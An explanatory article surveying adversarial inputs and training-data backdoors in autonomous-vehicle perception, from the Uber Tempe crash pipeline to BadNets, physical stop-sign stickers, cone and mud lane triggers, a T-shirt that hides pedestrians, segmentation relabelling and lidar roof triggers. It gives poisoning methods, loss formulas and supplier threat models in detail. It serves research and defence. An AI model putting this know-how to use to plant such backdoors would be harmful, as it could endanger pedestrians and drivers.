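# Backdoors and adversarial inputs in autonomous-vehicle perception: how they work, how they are tested for, and how regulators respond

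## How a driving system sees, and where it can be tampered with

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for some or all of a trip. To do that, its computers need a constantly updated description of the surroundings, including where the lane runs, what the signs show, how far away objects are, which of them are people and which way those people are walking. Perception models produce this description from the data of cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sensors. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large set of labelled examples.

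A trained network contains no written rule for "stop sign" that an engineer could check, which leaves room for two kinds of tampering. An attacker can interfere with the training to give the network a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen object or pattern, the trigger, appears. An attacker can also leave the network unchanged and alter its input on the road, for example by putting a printed pattern on a sign or pointing a laser at a sensor. Neither is easy to recognise from outside, because perception models also make many mistakes that nobody caused on purpose.

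### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

One such mistake led to an unusually complete public record of a driving system at work. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system had computed in the seconds before the crash.

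Uber's car carried one lidar on the roof with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. The lidar and radar units did some initial processing themselves before passing the results to the main system, which processed the camera images itself. The next step is detection, in which the software picks out objects and assigns each one a class. The classes in Uber's system were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". Tracking then links detections from successive frames (single camera images or lidar scans) into a history, from which the software works out heading and speed. Fusion combines data from the sensors. Uber's system did this with a priority scheme that favoured some sensors over others and newer observations over older ones.

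Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar data, it reclassified her as an unknown object at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle again at 4.2 seconds, then switched between the two labels for the next second and a half. It classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds and never identified her as a pedestrian.

The changes in classification mattered because Uber's software used an object's class to predict where it would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. Each change of class also erased the object's tracking history, so a person walking steadily across the road appeared as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the neighbouring lane.

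Planning turns predictions into a path and a speed. The pedestrian was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and the planner chose to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked. The system then withheld all braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. After that, it began only a gentle slowdown, because the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the collision and its designers had not allowed hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and that Uber's poor handling of safety risk contributed.

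Radar first detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away, and the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop within the system's own braking limits. The sensors had therefore detected her in time, and the harm came from how later steps handled a label that kept changing. An attacker who wants a car to misbehave has to get an error through those same steps, where tracking over several frames may well smooth it out.

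### Designs that merge the steps

Newer systems produce fewer readable intermediate results than Uber's chain, which had one at each hand-over. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry moved from separate modules for pedestrians, tracking cars and traffic lights to fewer, larger models. The end-to-end design takes this furthest, using a single network to turn camera images into a path or a steering command. Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo has published a research model, EMMA, that goes directly from raw camera data to planned trajectories.

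The system in Waymo's own robotaxis sits in between. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, while a vision-language model tuned on driving data handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle by the road. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Training adjusts the whole chain together, but the model still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, warns that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risk. Waymo is commenting on its rivals here, but Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri make a similar point in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous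 Systems* about tightly coupled designs in general, where a disturbance in perception can directly alter the low-level controls. A network that goes from pixels to steering also leaves no record like the one in Tempe, where investigators could read every label change, unless its designers add one.

### Ordinary failures, adversarial inputs and backdoors

Glare is the standard example of an ordinary failure. Low sun spoils the picture for any camera pointed at it, and nobody chooses which mistake the system then makes. In October 2024 the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that the software fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its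 cameras, or warns the driver too late. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA requested more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

With an adversarial input, somebody has. The idea dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial examples". They took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ such that

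$$f(x + r) = l.$$

They found such changes for every network they studied, usually too faint for a person to notice. The effect is very different from that of bad visibility. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still got 51% right when random noise made them hardly readable, but none right after a computed change about one sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately, even on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear way networks respond to their inputs, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up when they all push the same way. They also gave a quick method for producing these changes.

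Those attacks changed image files. A road sign is harder to attack because the pattern has to survive printing and still work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017, usually cited as 2018) designed black and white stickers for a stop sign by optimising over pictures of the sign in many conditions, and shaped them to look like graffiti. In their stationary test, the network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 camera positions, which were between 5 and 40 feet away. In video from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, it made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

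The experiment had limits that popular accounts tend to omit. The researchers had full knowledge of the network they attacked (a white-box attack). The network was a classifier, which names the sign in a picture already cropped to it, and the researchers cropped the pictures by hand. With looser, random crops, the rate of the intended misreading fell to an average of 70%. A real car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector, and other successful physical attacks on detectors followed in 2018.

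A backdoor changes the model instead. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who sends out the training of a sign detector and gets back finished weights. They worked with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three groups: stop, speed limit and warning. Playing the dishonest trainer, they pasted a small picture, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop-sign images, relabelled those copies "speed limit", and trained on the mixture. The network learned to read signs and also learned that a yellow square turns a stop sign into a speed limit. To see whether this carried over to the street, they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network reported a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards and made sure that no cars were around.)

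The paper includes a control showing that a yellow square is not an adversarial pattern. An honestly trained network still classified 82.0% of signs with the square correctly, against 90.0% without it, while a network with a backdoor for random wrong answers classified 1.3% correctly. The attacker can therefore choose an ordinary trigger, whereas the shapes on Eykholt's stickers had to be computed. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples were eliminated, reasoning that neural networks are meant to pick out particular features and treat them specially.

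### Attack success and clean accuracy

Two numbers recur in this research. Accuracy on clean data is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker intended. Eykholt and colleagues define it strictly, so that an image the model would have misread anyway earns the attacker no credit:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{images read correctly when clean and as the target when altered}}{\text{images read correctly when clean}}$$

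The 84.8% figure is the share of frames in which the sign was misclassified, so it does not measure how often a car would run the sign. A car that took a simple majority vote over such frames would get the sign wrong on nearly every approach, while one that read the sign once from a map and remembered it might never get it wrong.

A backdoored model can score well on clean accuracy for the plain reason that a clean test set contains no triggers. The customer in the BadNets scenario holds back some images, checks that the returned network reaches an agreed accuracy on them, and accepts it. None of those images has a yellow square on the sign, so the hidden behaviour never gets a chance to cost a point. Even if one image in a thousand happened to carry the trigger, it could lower the score by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Gu and colleagues reported these results, in per cent,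 for three different triggers:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, average accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean speed-limit signs only | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with trigger, read as speed limit | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The top row would reassure most buyers, and the flower version of the tampered network is even more accurate than the clean network. In the middle row, the bomb version's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs is 12 points lower, which might have made someone comparing the networks class by class suspicious. But that comparison requires a clean network, and a customer who already had one would have had little reason to buy another.

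Testing accuracy on clean images also fails to reveal adversarial inputs. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these inputs lie in small pockets around normal images and that random sampling almost never hits those pockets, so a larger test set of the same kind would not help much.

### Where an attacker can reach in

| Point of entry | Access needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor | A line of sight to the vehicle, or a moment's contact with the lens | How the sensor works, sometimes its exact parameters; for some attacks the model as well |
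| The street scene | A sign, billboard, road surface or other object that the vehicle will pass | Usually the model's weights, or a similar model to practise on |
| Pretrained weights | A site from which developers download models | The model's original task and a fair guess at its reuse |
| Outsourced data, labels or training | A part in collecting, labelling or training | The trigger and the label to attach to it; not the customer's test images |

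Research has concentrated on the top half of the table. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for autonomous driving and found that 63.0% of the attacks altered the physical scene and 27.8% targeted a sensor. Two thirds of the attacks assumed white-box knowledge, and only 9.3% were black-box attacks, which need no access to the system's internals. Some of these were transfer attacks, designed on a model the attacker owns and then tried on another. The high white-box share is a reason for caution about headline success rates, although Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model.

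Sensor attacks in the survey include laser pulses that add false points to a lidar scan, radio signals that make a radar detect an obstacle that isn't there, and sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser. Other attacks require physical access to the car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a sticker with small dots on the camera, without altering any object outside the car.

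Some attacks that alter the scene require no knowledge of a neural network. A stereo camera estimates depth by matching points between two images, and repeating patterns can disrupt the matching. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on one commercial camera. Half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework.

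Tampering with weights or data takes more patience. The attacker has to get in months or years before the car drives, hope that the backdoor survives later development, and then still arrange for the trigger to appear on the road. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. Developers often download a network trained for one task and retrain only its last layers for another, so the researchers retrained their backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from one without a backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. The backdoor weakened but persisted because the groups of neurons that responded to the trigger were in layers that were not retrained. When the researchers amplified those neurons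 before handing the network over for retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs, but also fell noticeably on clean ones, to 68.3%.

BadNets assumes a dishonest trainer who can change anything about the training as long as the finished network passes inspection. In some of their earlier tests on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the poisoned network would learn properly. A firm that only supplies images, or a worker who only draws boxes around pedestrians, has no control over those settings and must rely on the poisoned examples alone.

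## Backdoors planted in camera training data

Poisoned examples alone can plant a backdoor because training treats every labelled example in the same way. For each one, the procedure computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the label, and it adjusts the weights to bring the total down. When some examples carry a trigger and a label of the attacker's choosing, that total has two parts. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, write it as

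$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \mathcal{L}(M(x;\theta),\,y) \;+ \sum_{(x^t,y^t)\in D_t} \mathcal{L}(M(x^t;\theta),\,y^t)$$

where $M$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, $D_c$ the clean images $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $D_t$ the triggered images $x^t$ with the attacker's labels $y^t$. The developer sees one dataset and minimises one sum.

A small $D_t$ can be enough because the two parts hardly conflict. If no clean image contains the trigger, reacting to it doesn't increase the first sum. The second sum is also easy to reduce, because the trigger looks much the same each time and always comes with the same kind of error, whereas pedestrians or lane markings vary from one image to the next. The two parts start to conflict only if the trigger also appears in clean images with correct labels. An attacker therefore wants a trigger that looks ordinary on a road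 but rarely occurs in the training data.

### Two traffic cones and a false lane

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) present what they describe as the first backdoor for lane detection. A lane-detection network returns the lane boundaries in an image as a list $[l_1, \dots, l_n]$, in which each boundary is a series of points. Its output has no classes, so the attacker has to draw a false lane rather than swap one class for another, as in BadNets.

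Han and colleagues used two traffic cones as their trigger, one standing and one lying on its side, in the neighbouring lane close to the boundary. Cones are common enough that neither a developer nor a passenger would think them odd. The researchers searched common traffic datasets and did not find this arrangement in any of them.

They poisoned the data in two ways. The first uses wrong labels. The attacker edits the cones into an image, picks one boundary $l_k$ and redraws it so that it bends into the next lane:

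$$[l_1, \dots, l_k, \dots, l_n] \;\rightarrow\; [l_1, \dots, l_k^t, \dots, l_n]$$

The other boundaries stay correct. Anyone who looked at the image with its label drawn on it could spot the error, so this method depends on a dataset too large for people to check.

The second method produces labels that look correct, and it exploits the routine resizing of images before training. Cameras record larger images than most networks accept. In this experiment, the images measured 1,280 by 720 pixels, and one of the networks took them at 320 by 180. A scaling function computes each pixel of the small image from nearby pixels of the large one, giving some much more weight than others. By changing mainly the heavily weighted pixels, an attacker can make an image that looks normal at full size but becomes a different picture when it shrinks.

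Han and colleagues started with an image $s_0$ of a road bending right, correctly labelled. They took a second image of a road bending left and added the cones, which gave $s_1^t$. Then they searched for an altered image $s_0^*$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{s_0^*} \left( \lVert s_0^* - s_0 \rVert_2 + \lVert \text{scale}(s_0^*) - s_1^t \rVert_2 \right).$$

The first term keeps the large image close to the original, and the second makes the shrunken version match the left-hand bend with the cones. A person checking the file sees a right-hand bend with no cones and a correct label, but the network receives a left-hand bend with cones, labelled as a right-hand bend.

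To do this, the attacker has to know the scaling function, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane models that Han and colleagues examined used one of the same four, so an attacker could prepare images for each and mix them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who looked at the images after scaling could see the cones and the wrong label. They think this is unlikely in practice, because scaling and training usually run as one pipeline and people inspect the raw files.

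For the wrong-label experiment they poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public dataset of highway scenes. That is 0.6% to 2.8% of the images. They trained four lane networks of different designs on the result and tested each on 50 clean images and on the same 50 with the cones added. Since a lane is not simply right or wrong, they measured a rotation angle. If $P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ the point to which the true lane leads and $P_t$ the point to which the predicted lane leads, the angle is

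$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g} \cdot \overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert \, \lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}.$$

An angle of zero means that the predicted lane leads where it should. The averages, in degrees, were:

| | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network, cones present | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Backdoored network, clean images | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
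| Backdoored with 20 images, cones present | 22.3 | 24.6 | 15.8 | 23.4 |
| Backdoored with 100 images, cones present | 24.6 | 25.4 | 20.8 | 24.6 |
| All backdoored versions, cones present | 23.1 | 25.7 | 18.5 | 24.0 |

The top row shows that the cones alone don't disrupt any of the lane detectors. The first 20 poisoned images produce most of the effect. Using 100 instead of 20 added 5 degrees for UltraFast and less than 2.5 degrees for the others. The correct-label method, which altered 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images, was about as effective, with average angles between 21.3 and 34.9 degrees on triggered images. However, these are averages over single images, and they don't show how many of the 50 predictions would have taken a car out of its lane.

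Han and colleagues also tested the attack on two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a parking area and on a normal road. In one run, the ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees at the roadside. The trials are presented as pictures and videos of individual runs, which show that a false lane can affect a vehicle's steering but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

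### Making objects vanish, change class or appear

An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a position and a class, so an attacker can poison the label of one object in an image without changing the others. If the attacker deletes the box around an object that carries the trigger, the network learns to treat such objects as background. Changing the box's class teaches the network to misclassify them, and adding a box where there is only a trigger teaches it to detect an object that isn't there.

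Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, adapted the two-part loss to this kind of output. Each part now has a term for the class $c$ and a term for the box $P$, and hats mark the attacker's false values:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{D_p}\!\left[L_{\text{class}}(\hat{c}) + L_{\text{box}}(\hat{P})\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_c}\!\left[L_{\text{class}}(c) + L_{\text{box}}(P)\right]$$

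Here $D_p$ contains the poisoned images and $D_c$ the clean ones. To make an object disappear, the researchers set its bounding box to $[0,0,0,0]$. They also scaled the trigger to the size of the object, because a real trigger covers fewer pixels on a distant person than on a nearby one. They found that fixed-size triggers were the main reason such attacks failed in the physical world.

Unlike the first formula, this one adds two averages, so the poisoned images together carry as much weight as the clean ones, however few they are. Only someone who runs the training can choose that weighting. A data supplier is limited to the plain sum, in which each poisoned image counts once.

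### People who disappear

For *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear online for about $3.50 and filmed volunteers wearing it. They drew boxes around everybody except the person in the blue shirt. They also filmed people in black and yellow shirts with the same bear and drew boxes around them, so that the network would learn to miss a person only when the blue colour and the bear appeared together.

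They then tested the trained detectors on 19 videos totaling about 11,800 frames, shot indoors and outdoors, including in a crowded underground canteen. Three of the detectors were one-stage models, which locate and classify objects in a single pass. On average, the wearer went undetected in more than 98% of frames in nearly all of the six scenarios. Distance and lighting affected the results most because they determine how well the camera captures the logo. When the researchers instead planted the backdoor in a pretrained model and then fine-tuned it, as a developer reusing someone else's weights would, the rate fell to 78% for the one detector they tried.

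Poisoned data alone did not give one detector, Faster R-CNN, a backdoor. This detector first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. Ma and colleagues also had to interfere with its training, after which the average success rate was as high as 94%. They point out that a detector proposes many boxes for each object and that an attack must suppress them all to make the object disappear, which is harder than causing the detector to misclassify it.

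A later experiment on driving images found a much weaker effect. *Camouflage Backdoor Attack against Pedestrian Detection* (2023) used the rescaling trick on images from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in urban traffic. The researchers cut pedestrians out of other pictures, put a small white patch on them and hid them in ordinary street images without changing the labels. After scaling, the network's input showed a pedestrian with a patch and no box around them. The researchers trained four detectors with 5% of the images poisoned, then digitally added the patch to pedestrians in the test images.

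Average recall dropped by about 20% at most, although according to the abstract the model will fail to detect any pedestrian with the trigger. Average recall reflects both the share of pedestrians found and how closely the boxes fit them. The detector therefore probably still found most of the marked pedestrians, and some of the drop may come from boxes that shifted rather than from pedestrians it missed.

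### A re-test of the detector attacks

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-tested several published attacks in *BadDet+* and found that common ways of scoring them hid failures, which helps explain the gap between these results. An attack that changes an object's class usually counts as a success if the detector reports the false class, even if the detector also puts a second box with the correct class on the same object. With a 2022 attack called BadDet, Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's class for 95.7% of triggered traffic signs, and for 85.7% it reported the correct class as well. On photographs of real signs with a physical trigger, it still reported the correct class 99.0% of the time. Other detectors did replace the label. In the digital test, one from the widely used YOLO family still reported the correct class for only 3.1% of signs.

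For disappearances, Dunnett and colleagues counted the share of triggered signs that the detector no longer reported under their true class. They compared poisoning by deleted boxes with their own attack, which also changes the loss that the network minimises. It adds a penalty to the ordinary detection loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} -\log\left[1 - \sigma(z_{j,y_i} - \tau)\right]$$

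The sum runs over every predicted box $j$ that overlaps a triggered object $i$. The score $z_{j,y_i}$ measures how strongly the network believes in the object's true class $y_i$, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a value between 0 and 1. As the network grows confident of the truth, the bracket approaches zero and the penalty rises without limit. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The success rates, in per cent of signs, were:

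| | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted boxes, digital trigger | 59.0 | 4.2 | 94.4 | 65.1 |
| Deleted boxes, physical trigger | 14.5 | 0.5 | 70.3 | 35.5 |
| Added penalty, digital trigger | 93.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 93.0 |
| Added penalty, physical trigger | 59.6 | 62.0 | 85.2 | 65.6 |

Poisoned data alone again has little effect on Faster R-CNN, which agrees with what Ma and colleagues found using a different trigger. When the share of poisoned data was raised, the older attacks still failed or worked only when the detector's accuracy on clean images also fell. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that an attacker who cannot influence training cannot rely on making objects disappear. DINO is an exception in their table, so a supplier's chances of a successful attack depend heavily on which detector the customer uses.

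The values in every column also drop when the trigger is a real object. *CIS-BA* (2025) makes the same criticism of attacks whose triggers exist only as edits to an image file. A T-shirt trigger avoids this problem because the attacker films the shirt during poisoning and wears it again during the attack, which may partly explain its success.

Making a detector report false objects seems to be easier. Dunnett and colleagues did not redesign attacks of this kind, on the grounds that existing ones already perform well. According to *DETOUR* (2026), *Detector Collapse*, a 2024 attack that used everyday objects such as a basketball as triggers, could make a detector either produce false positives or stop detecting objects.

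### Mud on the road

Newer backdoor attacks on lane detection try to make the trigger look less like an edit. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DBALD, a method that adds a patch of mud or a small cone to the image of the road. DBALD first computes which part of the road most influences a lane-detection network's loss. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then paints the trigger there, while two extra terms keep the lane markings and nearby traffic intact.

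Liao and colleagues trained the networks to miss lanes, shift them sideways by 60 pixels, or rotate them by 9 degrees. With 10% of the training images poisoned and mud as the trigger, average success across four networks ranged from 80.7% to 95.4% on TuSimple and from 66.5% to 76.4% on CULane, which has busier city scenes. Success was measured per lane for missed lanes and per lane point, with a tolerance of 20 pixels, for shifted and rotated lanes, so these are not rates per drive.

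The comparison includes a version of Han and colleagues' cone attack. It averaged around 90% on TuSimple for three of the four networks, but between 63% and 69% on CULane. The original experiment used only TuSimple, so its clean-looking angles are probably due partly to the simplicity of highway scenes.

The poisoned share mattered less than one might expect. For the sideways shift on CULane, the results for two networks were:

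| Share poisoned | LaneATT, success (%) | RESA, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| 3% | 72.2 | 74.9 |
| 5% | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| 10% | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| 15% | 73.1 | 76.5 |

The curve is nearly flat above 3%, consistent with the early plateau for the cones. Trigger size mattered more. Shrinking the mud patch from 40 by 40 pixels to 10 by 10 cut success on LaneATT from 74.2% to 32.2%, so an attacker would need a fairly large mud patch for the backdoor to work at a distance.

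Real triggers did worse than painted ones here too. Liao and colleagues took 100 photographs with actual cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night, and the sideways shift had a success rate of 57%. In 50 photographs with real mud, the rate was 62%. They had not trained the network on those roads, which makes the test harder and more realistic. Simulated rain, blur and partial covering lowered the success rate for cones to between 45% and 49%.

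A natural trigger also creates a problem for the attacker, because the more it resembles ordinary dirt, the more likely ordinary dirt is to activate the backdoor, possibly while the developer is still testing. Liao and colleagues filtered their triggers for similarity to harmless patterns and still reported a false-positive rate of 8.2% on untouched data. The arrangement of a standing and a fallen cone is less prone to accidental activation.

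### Relabelling pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which gives a car a detailed map of where the road ends and the pavement begins. Earlier backdoors made segmentation models label objects as background. Zhang and colleagues extended these attacks to four kinds of error and tested one example of each on BDD100K, a dataset of varied driving scenes. The backdoored models labelled cars as people, cars as road, empty road as cars, and pavement as road. The last error involves no object, but it could mark pavement as a place to drive.

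Their attacker poisons part of the data without access to the victim's network. They trained a substitute network on similar images and used it to choose the trigger's shape, size, position and transparency. They also used it to find pairs of classes that a network represents in similar ways, such as cars and road. The triggers were faint circles or triangles. Triggers for cars were about an eighth as wide as the car.

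With 20% of the training images poisoned, between 91% and 98% of the targeted pixels changed to the attacker's class across three networks, and accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of an unpoisoned network. Twenty percent is a large share for a supplier to control. At 5%, the lowest share tested, the rates for the four errors were still 88% to 93% on the main network.

Pedestrians were harder to erase than cars. When Zhang and colleagues tried to have people classified as road, the classification changed for 75% of their pixels, compared with 41% for cyclists and other riders and 1% for trains. They attribute the failure with trains to how rarely trains appear in the dataset, which leaves few examples to poison. The 75% pools the pixels of all people, so it could mean that many people each had a quarter of their outline left or that fewer people vanished entirely, a difference that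 matters when a car has to brake.

The researchers also made the backdoor conditional. In one version, the model labeled a car as road only if the car carried the trigger and was red, and about 90% of the targeted pixels changed label. A tester who put the right sticker on a blue car would see nothing unusual. Zhang and colleagues suggest printing such triggers and sticking them to parked cars, but their reported tests use digital ones.

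### Who could poison a developer's data

Han and colleagues base their threat on the common practice of paying outside firms to annotate driving data. They also refer to TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. How an outside firm could plant a backdoor depends on its job. A firm that only returns labels can draw a false lane but can't add cones to the images, so it would need a trigger that they already contain. A firm that only sells images can stage or edit in a trigger, but if someone else adds the labels, it needs something like the rescaling trick. Planting a backdoor is easiest for a contractor who delivers both, as Ma and colleagues did when they filmed their volunteers and drew the boxes themselves. A firm that runs the training can add penalties like those that made signs disappear so reliably.

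Not knowing the customer's network is less of an obstacle. The cone attack doesn't require that knowledge, because the same poisoned images worked on four network designs. Liao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and has the training data, but their comparison suggests that this helps little. Placing the mud at random instead of at the most sensitive spot lowered the success rate for the sideways shift from 74.2% to 68.5% on one network and from 76.9% to 69.4% on another.

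Volume is a more serious constraint. Suppose a supplier provides 5% of a developer's images. To poison 0.6% of the full dataset, the share that sufficed for the cones, it would have to poison about one in nine of the images it delivers. To reach the 5% used in the segmentation test, it would have to poison all of them, and a spot check would have a good chance of finding the problem. These experiments varied the share of poisoned images within fixed public datasets, which are small compared with those of a company with a fleet on the road. They don't show whether a few dozen consistent images would still work among millions, or whether the number has to grow with the dataset.

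Curation helps only if it treats poisoned images differently from clean ones. A developer who trains on a random selection ends up with fewer poisoned images but, on average, the same share of them. Adding data from other sources lowers the share. Having a second firm label the same images independently would expose many false lanes and missing boxes. Looking at images at the size the network receives would expose the rescaling trick. A developer might also search for unusual scenes to improve performance in rare situations, but this could help the attacker by selecting the images with an odd pair of cones.

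Retraining on clean data weakens these backdoors but does not reliably remove them. In one network, 50 more passes through clean data reduced the mud trigger's success rate from 74% to 64%. In the segmentation study, fine-tuning on a clean set equal to 1% of the data changed little, while 10% reduced the success rates of the four main attacks to between 49% and 58%. Both tests assume that the developer has data known to be clean. A company that trains each new version from scratch on its whole archive would reintroduce the backdoor each time, at least until newer images had sufficiently diluted the poisoned ones.

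All of this evidence comes from researchers who poisoned datasets and attacked networks they had trained themselves, not from attacks on carmakers. Han and colleagues base their case for a malicious supplier on how the industry buys its data and on IARPA's concern, and they do not cite an incident. The industry has taken some interest, as two of the researchers who developed the mud trigger list an affiliation with the Chinese carmaker Changan. All of the networks used only camera images, while a vehicle that also carries lidar has a second measurement of whether a person is standing in the road.

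## Backdoors in lidar and camera-lidar fusion

A lidar turns each echo of its laser pulses into a point $(x, y, z, \iota)$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the point's position and the intensity $\iota$ measures how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. A full scan has around 100,000 points, but they thin out with distance, so a pedestrian far down the road may produce only a few.

A detector first sorts this point cloud into a regular structure. PIXOR lays a grid over the scene from above and marks which cells contain points. VoxelNet divides the space into small blocks, and PointPillars divides it into vertical columns. Further layers then detect shapes in the cells and return a three-dimensional box for each object, with its position, size and heading. An error in a box can change how far away a car appears or how much of the lane it seems to fill.

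An attacker can change any pixel in an image file and later print a sticker that looks much the same. A lidar sensor, however, records a point only where a pulse hits something and enough light returns, so a pattern of points drawn in a file may not match any object that someone could build. Even a buildable object returns fewer points from farther away, and the intensity of those points depends on the object's material and the viewing angle. If the poisoned scans don't reproduce these effects, the network learns a trigger that the real sensor never records.

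### A bag on the roof

In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) presented what they call the first study of such backdoors. They are a different team from the one behind the segmentation attacks. They simulated laser beams hitting an everyday object to work out which points it would add to a scan. The object acts as the trigger and sits on a car's roof, where nothing blocks the lidar's view of it.

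To choose the exact spot, the attacker trains a substitute detector of the same design as the victim's and solves

$$\max_{\tau_c} \sum_{x \in S_t} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x - v + v')\big), \qquad d(\tau_c, v_c) < \epsilon.$$

Here $v$ is the car's points in scan $x$, $v'$ is the same car with the trigger centred at $\tau_c$, and $f_\theta$ is the substitute's internal representation of the car. The solution is the trigger position that changes this representation most on average over many scans $S_t$. The constraint keeps the trigger close to the car's centre $v_c$, on the roof. The attacker then deletes the car's box from the label.

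When 14% of the training scans were poisoned and the trigger was a ball with a 40 cm radius, PIXOR missed 92% of the marked cars in a public dataset. A ball placed at random on the roof hid 74% of the cars, and a ball with half that radius at the best spot hid 71%. Poisoning 2% of the scans hid more than half the cars. The same attack hid 83% of cars from PointPillars and 63% from VoxelNet.

A car without a box is easy to notice, so the researchers also tried attaching the trigger to fake cars, which are clusters of points that the network represents much like a car but that people don't recognise as one. Fifty volunteers identified them in only 13.5% of cases. This version had a lower success rate, 75%.

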